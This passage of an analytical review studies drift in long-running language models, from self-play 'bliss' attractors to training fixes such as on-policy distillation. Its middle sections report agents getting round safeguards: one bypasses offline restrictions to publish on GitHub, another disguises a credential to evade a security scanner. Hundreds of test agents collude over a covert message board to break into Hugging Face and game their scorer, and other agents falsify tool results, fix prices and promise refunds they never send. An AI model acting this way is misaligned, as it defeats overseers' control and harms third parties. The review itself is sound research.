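The test itself may have produced some of the end states, because a pair of models with nothing left to say at turn 10 still has to fill another 20 turns. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the two instances wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. Each announced that it would let the other have the last word, but the software kept prompting them for messages, so they exchanged more symbols and farewells. Together with Claude Opus 4's tendency to leave after seven turns, this suggests that the later part of a self-play transcript partly reflects what models write when they have finished the conversation but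 have to continue.

This kind of escalation can also happen without a second copy of the model. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who sent only the word "hi" each turn. After about seven turns of puzzled replies, the model usually began a story or some other entertainment and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi". Since the user contributed almost nothing, the model must have been building on its own earlier messages.

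### Where debates end in embedding space

Researchers had found drift in self-play before the bliss state became well known. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its specified personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Ko and Geiping (2026) cite that study in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* and ask whether different models drift toward different states.

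Models from six developers held 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One participant supported a statement and the other opposed it, and each received arguments for its side. Some debates were between two copies of the same model, and others were between two different models.

To compare the results, Ko and Geiping used a smaller network to convert each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for messages with similar content. They subtracted each topic's average embedding to remove differences that came only from the subject of the debate. They defined the endpoint of each debate as its last message.

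Let s_{A,i} be the endpoints of model A across topics, and μ_A their average. The spread of A's endpoints, and the average squared distance between those of two models A and B, are

$$W(A) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i \lVert s_{A,i}-\mu_A\rVert^2, \qquad d^2(A,B) = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i,j}\lVert s_{A,i}-s_{B,j}\rVert^2$$

The basin separation score compares the distance to the nearest other model with A's own spread:

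$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \frac{\min_{B\neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above one as a sign that a model's endpoints occupy a region of their own. But expanding the squares gives

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B)+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where B is the nearest model. The score is therefore above one whenever B's endpoints vary at all. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would each score 2, and four of the eight published scores are lower than that. The scores alone can't establish that the regions are separate. Ko and Geiping also computed an F-ratio, a standard comparison of the variation between groups with the variation within them, which doesn't have this built-in minimum.

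Their plots and controls are better evidence. The models' average paths began close together and moved apart over the 20 turns. This also happened when both participants had the neutral role of "discussant", so the instruction to argue did not cause the separation. When the researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the endpoints fell in similar regions each time. A different embedding method produced a similar pattern.

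### When two different models meet

In mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. Let s_A and s_B be where the two models end on a topic when each debates itself, and m_A where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's endpoint, and 1 means it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, at 0.27, and moved less than its partner in every pairing, though the difference was tiny with Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, at 0.67, but the published list of pairs includes only one partner for it, its close relative GPT-4o mini.

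When two models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The final messages of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 per cent closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were very slightly further apart.

Some of this convergence would occur without any change of style, because two messages from the same debate respond to the same points. The formula for the pull is also biased upward. If B had no effect on A, and A's endpoints in two debates differed only by chance, the average pull would still be above zero, because the random part of s_A appears in both brackets of the numerator. This bias is larger for models whose endpoints vary more, so these models can appear more easily influenced than they are. Comparing repeated self-play runs in the same way would show how much of the measured pull is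 due to chance.

The content of the debates supports the claim that models influence their partners. Another model scored every message for eight traits, including flattery, agreement and comments about the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 out of 1 for such comments, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, and its partners made more of them than they did when debating copies of themselves. In Anthropic's own test, half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations were also mainly about the conversation itself. In the debates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 had the strongest effect on their partners' flattery.

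Ko and Geiping also asked each model to rate its opinion from 1 to 5 after every turn. With neutral roles, the models settled at different levels and did not become steadily more extreme. Grok 4.1 remained more supportive of the statements, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint. In mixed debates with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. In some cases, GPT models told to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, which is a form of goal drift because the system prompt had assigned them a side.

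### Loops that need no character

Some attractors appear in tasks so simple that a preference or personality could hardly explain them. According to Ko and Geiping, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The text settled into a stable cycle, alternating between two versions. Wang and colleagues attributed the cycle to the way next-token prediction reinforces itself.

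Any system that always turns the same input into the same output must eventually repeat itself if the number of possible texts is finite, but the cycle here is notably short. Tacheny (2026), also cited by Ko and Geiping, extended the experiment by instructing the model to negate a text, and found that the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether the texts converged or kept changing.

A model can also have several attractors. Ko and Geiping cite Bricknell (2026), who found distinct clusters of end states in DeepSeek-V3 that could be predicted from the opening conversation. An end state can therefore reflect how the conversation began as well as which model produced it.

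### Why bliss?

The best-known explanation comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He compares self-play to asking an image model to copy a picture, then copy the result, hundreds of times. In his examples, ChatGPT changed the picture slightly with each copy, and the people in it eventually became grotesque caricatures of Black people, whatever the original showed. Alexander suggests that a slight bias towards diversity, invisible in a single picture, accumulated over the copies.

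Alexander thinks Claude has a similar slight bias towards talking about consciousness and spirituality. Anthropic presumably trained it to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the character that best fits those traits is, in his words, "kind of a hippie". He calls this explanation "just a theory". It resembles the persona accounts.

A simple equation shows when a small bias grows. Let x_t measure how spiritual message t is. Each reply carries over a share r of the tone of the message before it and adds a small push b:

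$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + b$$

Suppose x starts at 0, b is 0.01, and a value of 1 would be obvious to any reader. If r is 0.5, x never exceeds 0.02. If r is 0.99, x reaches 0.26 after 30 turns and eventually approaches 1. If r is 1.1, so that each reply exaggerates the last, x passes 1 before turn 30. A user who keeps asking about flatworm genetics, to use Alexander's example, brings x back down at every turn.

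In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two Anthropic researchers who studied the transcripts, broadly accept this account, which Bowman found "about right". Fish was surprised that the conversations nearly always went to the same extreme, though not that they went to one. The interviewers raised a more serious difficulty. If each instance exaggerates the other's tone, the conversation should become ever more ecstatic, but long conversations go from excited to calm to nearly silent. Fish added that the discussion of consciousness could likewise have become ever more philosophical, but it gave way to something else.

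Changes in more than one quantity could explain these phases. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests four candidates. Each turn might make the conversation simpler, more self-referential, more confident or harder to contradict, and the bliss state shows all four strongly. Increasing simplicity would fit both the silence at the end and the single emoji that later models exchanged without any spiritual stage. Ko and Geiping's results also limit the idea of amplification, because the models' opinions levelled off.

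Another explanation is that there is no user. The assistant character exists to help someone, and without that person the model is left with the gaps in the character that nostalgebraist described in *the void*. Ko and Geiping connect this with the suggestion that, without a human partner, the character settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. Two such assistants might plausibly compliment each other and ask about their inner lives. But the bliss state still appeared in 13 per cent of the alignment tests, where an auditor was supplying tasks. The task may have been finished or forgotten by then, but we can't tell from the published percentage.

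The third possibility is that the model prefers bliss and steers towards it. When researchers showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the interactions as positive and joyous, if it had experiences at all, and concluded that they should continue. One participant in the forum discussion took this as near proof of a preference. Someone pointed out in reply that calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation towards it, and that the model might say the same of many other states. This person also noted that Claude's choices in Anthropic's preference tests favoured useful projects, such as designing a cheap water filter for a poor region. If the instances were following their preferences, they could have worked on a project like that.

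The early exits are also evidence against a preference for bliss. Two instances that wanted to reach it would have had reason to stay past turn seven, unless they did not know where the conversation was heading.

The forum post also proposes that bliss could be a breakdown. Identical copies might lose track of which is which, or turn to vague language when they can't resolve a question about their own consciousness. Bliss disappeared in later, more capable models, which would fit this explanation, but those models were also trained differently. Bowman similarly argued that earlier generations differed in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the cause.

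Several experiments could separate the first three explanations:

| Experiment | Amplified bias | Missing user | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one copy with a partner that sends calm, neutral replies | Slower or no build-up | Depends on whether the partner needs help | The model still steers towards bliss |
| Interrupt at turn 20 with a practical problem | The build-up starts again afterwards | Bliss stays away while there is someone to help | The model cuts the problem short or returns by a new route |
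| Let the model choose between this conversation and another activity | No clear prediction | It chooses to help someone | It chooses bliss, even at some cost |

Researchers could also measure the amplification directly by giving a model unfinished conversations with different amounts of spiritual content and rating how spiritual its next message is. If that message is on average more spiritual than the one before it across a wide range of starting levels, repeated replies are enough to explain the build-up. The same test on older and newer models would show whether later training removed the initial bias or made the model less likely to exaggerate its partner's tone.

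### A direction without an outcome

The self-play results meet some of the conditions for an unintended goal better than the trading experiments did. Claude Opus 4's conversations repeatedly developed in the same direction from neutral openings, so the direction didn't come from examples an experimenter had planted. Different models given the same instructions ended their conversations differently, which suggests that their training caused the difference.

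The transcripts also show that a model's average behaviour can shift as its own text accumulates. In the example of careful and careless authors, a calibrated model's average error rate stayed the same when it sampled its own text. That result need not hold in self-play, because half of each instance's context is labelled as a user's text but comes from another assistant. The other assistant is warmer, more patient and more interested in consciousness than most people, so a model that has learned how people write may treat each message as evidence about what kind of conversation this is.

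These transcripts support one step of the argument about goals, that a tendency too weak to notice in short answers can grow in a long context. But the tendencies that grew were toward particular styles and subjects. A model with a goal would change its actions as circumstances changed, and work around obstacles to bring something about. None of the published descriptions of these end states includes such behaviour. Anthropic reports the opposite in its later comparison, a "lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". Some pairs invented a small task at the start, but it faded within a few turns. If the models had a strong tendency to form and keep their own goals, this is one of the places where it should have been easiest to see.

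The absence of a goal is still limited evidence, because the models could only send messages to copies of themselves and had no money, files or tools to acquire. A model with a definite aim might have had no way to act on it, and a preference that depends on some resource would never come up. An agent that runs for weeks with a bank account or access to a company's servers has far more ways to reveal a goal or preference.

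## Case reports from long-running agents

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent ran a simulated vending machine business. It started with $500 in its bank account, ordered stock from suppliers by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. The individual tasks are very easy, so a failure late in a run suggests a loss of coherence more than a lack of skill. A full run could exceed 20 million tokens, but the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. These contained its own reasoning and commands, the simulation's replies, and supplier emails written by another model.

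Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Often the agent had misread a delivery schedule or forgotten an order, and it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods still on their way had arrived, and its attempt to restock the machine failed. The agent then decided to close the business, which the simulation does not allow. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.

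When the agent messaged the FBI, it was acting on its own false statement that the business had closed. If the business had closed, the charges would have been improper. Someone who saw only the message might mistakenly think the agent had acquired a new aim.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up and begun to lose old messages. They found no clear correlation between when a run failed and when its context became full. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but a false belief can do damage while it is still in the context. If a breakdown lasts more than 30,000 tokens, the original mistake is no longer in the context. The breakdown then continues either because the agent keeps restating the mistake or because new problems in the neglected business keep alarming the agent.

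Newer models do much better. *AutoVend* (2026) describes the successor benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year and has an Arena version with several competing agents. In February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with about $8,000 on average, again from a start of $500. It also reported that the model promised a customer a refund it never sent, and agreed on prices with its competitors in the Arena. The prompt had told the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, so the model was competently pursuing a goal it had been given, a different kind of misconduct that became possible as long runs became more coherent.

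### Gemini's loops of self-criticism

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* collects reports from June to early August 2025 in which Google's Gemini chatbot berated itself while working on a task. In a case reported by PC Gamer, Gemini had repeatedly failed to fix a coding bug. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

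Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that it affected less than 1 per cent of Gemini traffic and that the company had already released partial fixes, according to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*. The loop is easy to explain without assuming a motive. By the end, the most recent context is one sentence repeated, which makes another repetition more likely, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments. It is less clear why the loop began with self-criticism, but frustrated programmers write such things, and a record full of failed fixes may have made that kind of text more likely.

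One case involved an action as well as words. A screenshot from June, described in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, showed Gemini writing that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted. It then deleted all the code files it had created. This could be an example of a written conclusion leading to an action, which was the weakest step in the argument about goals. But the model may have deleted the files simply because the code didn't work, and a screenshot is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

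### A wrong aim in the agent's own notes

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a failure that occurred when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the original *Pokémon Blue*. The agent worked from a description of the game, a list of its current goals and summaries of its past actions. The model wrote the goals and summaries itself, so false statements could spread to several parts of the context and take a very long time to remove. The agent then became fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals. The report calls this context poisoning.

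For example, a thirsty guard in the game lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini several times became convinced that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The agent's overall goal of finishing the game had not changed, although its persistent search for the Tea might look like goal misgeneralization to someone who saw only those hours. It searched because it believed the Tea would get it past the guard, and no training had rewarded it for collecting tea. The false belief probably came from training, since the model had learned about the remakes, and its own notes then preserved it. In a second run, the project told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to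 have worked at least partly, because the model avoided several confusions with other versions.

Google also found that the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it is copying old actions or pursuing a false subgoal. An agent that visits the same guard 20 times could be doing either.

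### An agent that ignored an instruction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use it, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused access.

In one internal evaluation, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it offline, then submitted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. When another company then tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the contest, Opus found the entry, used its method and credited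 it.

The model was following an instruction, though one that OpenAI had overruled, so its action shouldn't be read as a wish to escape or to publish. It may have forgotten the Slack rule during a long run, or remembered it and given the contest's instructions priority. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this kept the model aligned for longer. That supports forgetting as an explanation for such failures in general, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the model still remembered the rule when it submitted the entry.

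Forgetting explains another case less well. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked it for including a login credential. It disguised the credential, told the user this was to get past the scanner, and continued. A model that had forgotten about the scanner would have had no reason to disguise the credential. This model had learned about the restriction during the run and treated it as an obstacle.

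OpenAI attributes much of this to persistence. If a model stops at the first barrier, nobody sees how it would respond to later ones. The published account doesn't give context lengths or failure rates, so it can't show whether the model became more willing to break rules as its own text accumulated or just had more chances to break them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same month.

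The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness could not be used in the intended way. While looking for other ways to pass, some agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. The agent that started the main message board used its first message to ask for help with an impossible task.

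About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of these were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. The transcripts contain the agents' reasoning and commands, the results of those commands, and whatever the agents read on the board. METR doesn't give the share of each, but almost everything on the board was also model output, so an agent that read it was adding other agents' text to its own.

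### Why the agents joined in

METR used analysis agents to sort the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
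| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 per cent of these agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer, the program that would grade their work. For roughly 30 per cent, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for solutions. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most of the agents expressed both motives and METR says the two were often hard to separate. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

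In either case, the agents were trying to pass the test without doing what it was designed to measure. They often wrote that the attack was outside the task they had been given. One acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The first reason reflects the pressure an impossible task puts on an agent that has learned to seek a passing score, while the second came from what the agent had read on the board about its peers.

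### What reading the messages contributed

Agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. The agent that started it didn't know that others had set up a similar board about five hours earlier. Agents also independently invented some of the same conventions, such as personal mailboxes. So the inclination to cheat and to contact other agents didn't depend on reading this board.

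The choice of Hugging Face depended on it much more. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined. Participation had been about 20 per cent before an agent confirmed on the board that it could read files on Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects within hours.

But the messages could have influenced agents in several ways. They reported an opportunity that most agents would not have found alone, and any agent determined to learn about the scorer might have taken it, whatever its peers were doing. They also showed that others were taking part, which could make joining seem normal. Some were assignments, which agents may have treated as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may have made these messages more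 influential.

The board also kept a false belief circulating among the agents. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce passing answers. But they didn't submit these, because the published ExploitGym paper had convinced them that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. According to METR, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the answers would have passed. Much of the agents' later work, including the attack itself, was an attempt to get around this nonexistent check.

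This resembles context poisoning on a larger scale. The agent that started the board passed its notes, including this belief, to a new agent with the same task and far more time. The new agent accepted the notes and began to organize hundreds of other agents. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In the trading simulations, models that took over a drifted run often continued its pattern of investment. In this case, the new agent inherited a premise and a research programme, and it skillfully developed both.

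Agents could also restrain one another through messages. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked on the board whether anyone objected. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. However, such objections rarely limited what the agents did. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

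### What training contributed

OpenAI searched the research model's training records for similar conduct and found that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, a model had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It gained access anyway and copied the original into its answer, and the grader gave it a positive reward. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of the surrounding computer systems increased during one of those runs.

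The message board also had precedents, as agents in training had been leaving each other notes in shared systems since May 2026. In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training with an official collaboration tool and was then reinforced.

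OpenAI's report also says that the board took the models outside their typical training distribution. Both statements can be true, because cooperation among hundreds of agents with unrelated tasks was new even though seeking help through an improvised channel was not. The board may have worked like the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues studied, by presenting familiar cues in an unfamiliar situation.

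The incident is therefore weak support for the idea that unintended goals appear where training covers a model's own text least. It also differs from CoinRun because OpenAI's graders had rewarded cheating, which is goal misspecification. The agents seem to have already had the aim of passing by any available means when the runs began, and the long runs gave them time to act on it.

That aim doesn't explain why many agents shared discoveries that would not help with their own tasks, or why some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Often these agents believed they had already lost, because their transcripts showed that they had seen the answer. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, came under pressure from the others, and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score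 could reason this way, but it would have nothing to gain from helping. A trained habit of cooperating, or compliance with the group's requests, is a better explanation.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to discuss tasks that no model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22 per cent of the test (198 of 898) but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

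The effect of budget could occur without drift. Suppose an agent with an impossible task has a constant 1 per cent chance of finding and joining the board in each hour. About 10 per cent of agents would have joined after 10 hours and about 39 per cent after 50 hours, even though none had become more inclined to join. To show drift, OpenAI would need to report the chance of joining in each successive hour among agents that had not yet joined.

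After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and system prompt, so any effect of training depended heavily on the set-up. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because the product's software and prompt differ from the test set-up in other ways.

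### Missing base rates and controls

The 700 agents were mostly copies of one model, had similar tasks and read the same board, so their choices were not independent. A single message could redirect hundreds of them, which makes the whole incident closer to one observation than to 700 pieces of evidence for a common goal. Self-play differs because its conversations are separate, so 200 that end the same way show something about the model.

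The base rate is also uncertain, because OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had started. The 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of the total if there were 20,000 agents, and 2 per cent if there were 60,000. The share among agents with impossible tasks must have been higher. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, which leaves out the most useful comparison group, those that had impossible tasks and never found it. Selection is a bigger problem in the other cases, because people share screenshots of unusual behaviour, such as a chatbot insulting itself 86 times, and rarely post sessions where it fixed the bug.

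The records are imperfect. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified some tool results, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

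A controlled version of the incident would give copies of one model the same impossible tasks and vary only whether the board was empty, held neutral messages, or held the real ones. Researchers could also restart an agent many times from the moment before it first read the board, as Macar and colleagues did with sentences in a chain of thought. METR could not do this with the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

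Such an experiment would measure the effect of the messages but would not show where the aim came from. METR's investigation did not cover causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such misconduct can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. OpenAI's records show that training rewarded cheating and that cheating became more common before the incident, which makes a causal link plausible. To establish it, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without those rewards and give it the same tasks and messages.

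## What changes in training and context management reveal about the cause

Few researchers can retrain a frontier model to remove one suspected cause of drift. But developers often change how they train models or what they keep in context, to save money or raise accuracy, and each change is a rough experiment. Clearing the record stopped drift from growing in the trading simulation, and shortening it helped in the running sum, so the content of the context was evidently part of the cause in both tasks. Changes in training can test whether a lack of practice with self-generated text also matters, although most change several things at once.

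### Scheduled sampling

The early attempts date from 2015, when the models were small recurrent networks. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained a network to caption photographs. At each word of a training caption, the network received the real previous word with probability ε and its own prediction otherwise. Its target was always the next word of the real caption. The researchers lowered ε during training, so the network worked increasingly from its own words.

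The researchers also trained a network that received random words in place of its own predictions. The table shows two scores that measure how much the generated captions overlap with captions written by people.

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always the real one | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Real or random | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Real or the network's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Always the network's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

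Random words account for about a fifth of the improvement on the first score and half of it on the second. Some of the benefit therefore came from noisier training, as Schmidt later argued, rather than from training the network on its own mistakes.

The method's targets are also flawed. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the network has written "I took a walk", its next target is still the fifth word of the original, "walk", so training pushes it towards "I took a walk walk".

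Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the problem remains even with unlimited data. For texts of two words, where P is the true distribution and Q the model's, scheduled sampling minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}[P_1\|Q_1] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}[P_{2|z}\|Q_{2|z}] + (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}[P_2\|Q_{2|z}]$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the first and second word, and z is the first word the model receives. The last term compares the model's second word with P₂, the frequency of second words across all texts, because the real second word is unrelated to a first word the model made up.

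Suppose half the training texts are "good morning" and the other half are "happy birthday". With ε at 0.5, the best model under this objective follows "good" with "morning" 75 per cent of the time and with "birthday" 25 per cent of the time. As ε approaches zero, the split approaches 50–50, where the first word has no effect on the model's prediction of the second. Huszár speculated that the method had worked for captions partly because training stopped before it reached this optimum.

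Resistance to errors in the prefix is a good sign only if the model still uses the prefix when it is correct. A model that ignored its prefix entirely wouldn't be affected by its own earlier mistakes, but it also couldn't follow an instruction or finish an argument.

Ranzato and colleagues avoided the mismatched targets with reinforcement learning. After ordinary training, they had the network generate a gradually larger share of each text and rewarded it based on the finished text. It beat several other methods on summarization, translation and captioning when every network chose its most probable word at each step. However, the reward was the same kind of score they used for testing, so the gain could have come from training on that score as well as from practice with self-written prefixes.

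### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gives the model suitable targets for its own text, by taking them from a stronger model. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. At every position in that answer, the teacher model computes a probability for each possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
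3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The student minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\big)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y the student's answer, L_y its length, and p_S and p_T the probabilities of student and teacher. The important part is the second expectation, which draws y from the student. In older forms of distillation, y comes from a fixed dataset or from the teacher.

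Suppose a student model would write "The capital is Sydney" in 4 per cent of its answers about Australia, and the teacher model never would. The teacher's answers contain no examples of what to write after that mistake. A thousand of the student's answers would contain the mistake about 40 times, and after each one the teacher can assign a high probability to a correction.

Agarwal and colleagues used T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, tiny by current standards, as students. On-policy distillation improved them 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. In another test, on school mathematics, they varied the share of student-written text in training. Accuracy typically rose with that share once it exceeded 25 per cent. This is fairly direct evidence that the mismatch in prefixes had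 done harm, at least in small models on short tasks.

On-policy distillation has since become common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. Thinking Machines Lab's post *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites the Qwen team's results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Ordinary distillation scored 55.0 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 GPU hours. Adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 per cent and took 1,800 GPU hours.

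The difference between the last two results can't be due to exposure bias, because both methods train on the student's own text. The more likely reason is that on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer.

### When the teacher starts from the student's mistake

The teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote, so its predictions also show how a stronger model behaves in a weaker model's context. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher, which could solve the puzzle by itself, gave low probabilities to the words that began the wrong approach. But it did not penalize the wrong final answer, because the preceding text made that answer entirely predictable.

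*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this effect by having a teacher finish answers that a much smaller student had begun. The more text the student had written, the closer the teacher's accuracy fell to the student's. Training on only the first 30 per cent of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30 per cent barely improved the student.

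A teacher might do badly because the student's text contains errors or because its style is unfamiliar. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examined correct and incorrect student answers separately and found that the teacher's performance declined markedly with prefix length on the incorrect ones. It therefore recommends training on the whole answer when the student succeeds but only on the beginning when it fails. This suggests that the errors are the main cause. The teacher's weights are the same at every position, so it can't have lost its competence, but a context full of the student's mistakes makes that competence harder to use.

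*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) notes that when a student has fallen into a repetition loop, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so the two agree and the training signal that would correct the student vanishes. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes attempts to fix this by changing the student's text, including cutting answers short, having the teacher rewrite them, and having the teacher and student take turns within an answer.

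Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, asked whether a student learns anything from its failures under this method. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 mathematics problems that it solved in at most three-quarters of its attempts. The student did worse on the test in all eight set-ups they counted. During distillation, its predictions kept getting closer to the teacher's even when its accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that supervision from wrong prefixes can reinforce the errors. The same training software raised another student's accuracy from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent on easier problems.

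The evidence for harm is weaker than the eight-out-of-eight result suggests. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7 per cent on one run and 40.0 per cent on two others. Comparisons that share a baseline will all look bad if the baseline run was lucky. The successful control used a different student as well as easier problems. The experiment does show that moving a student closer to a teacher on self-generated text doesn't guarantee better answers.

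### Learning to correct one's own answers

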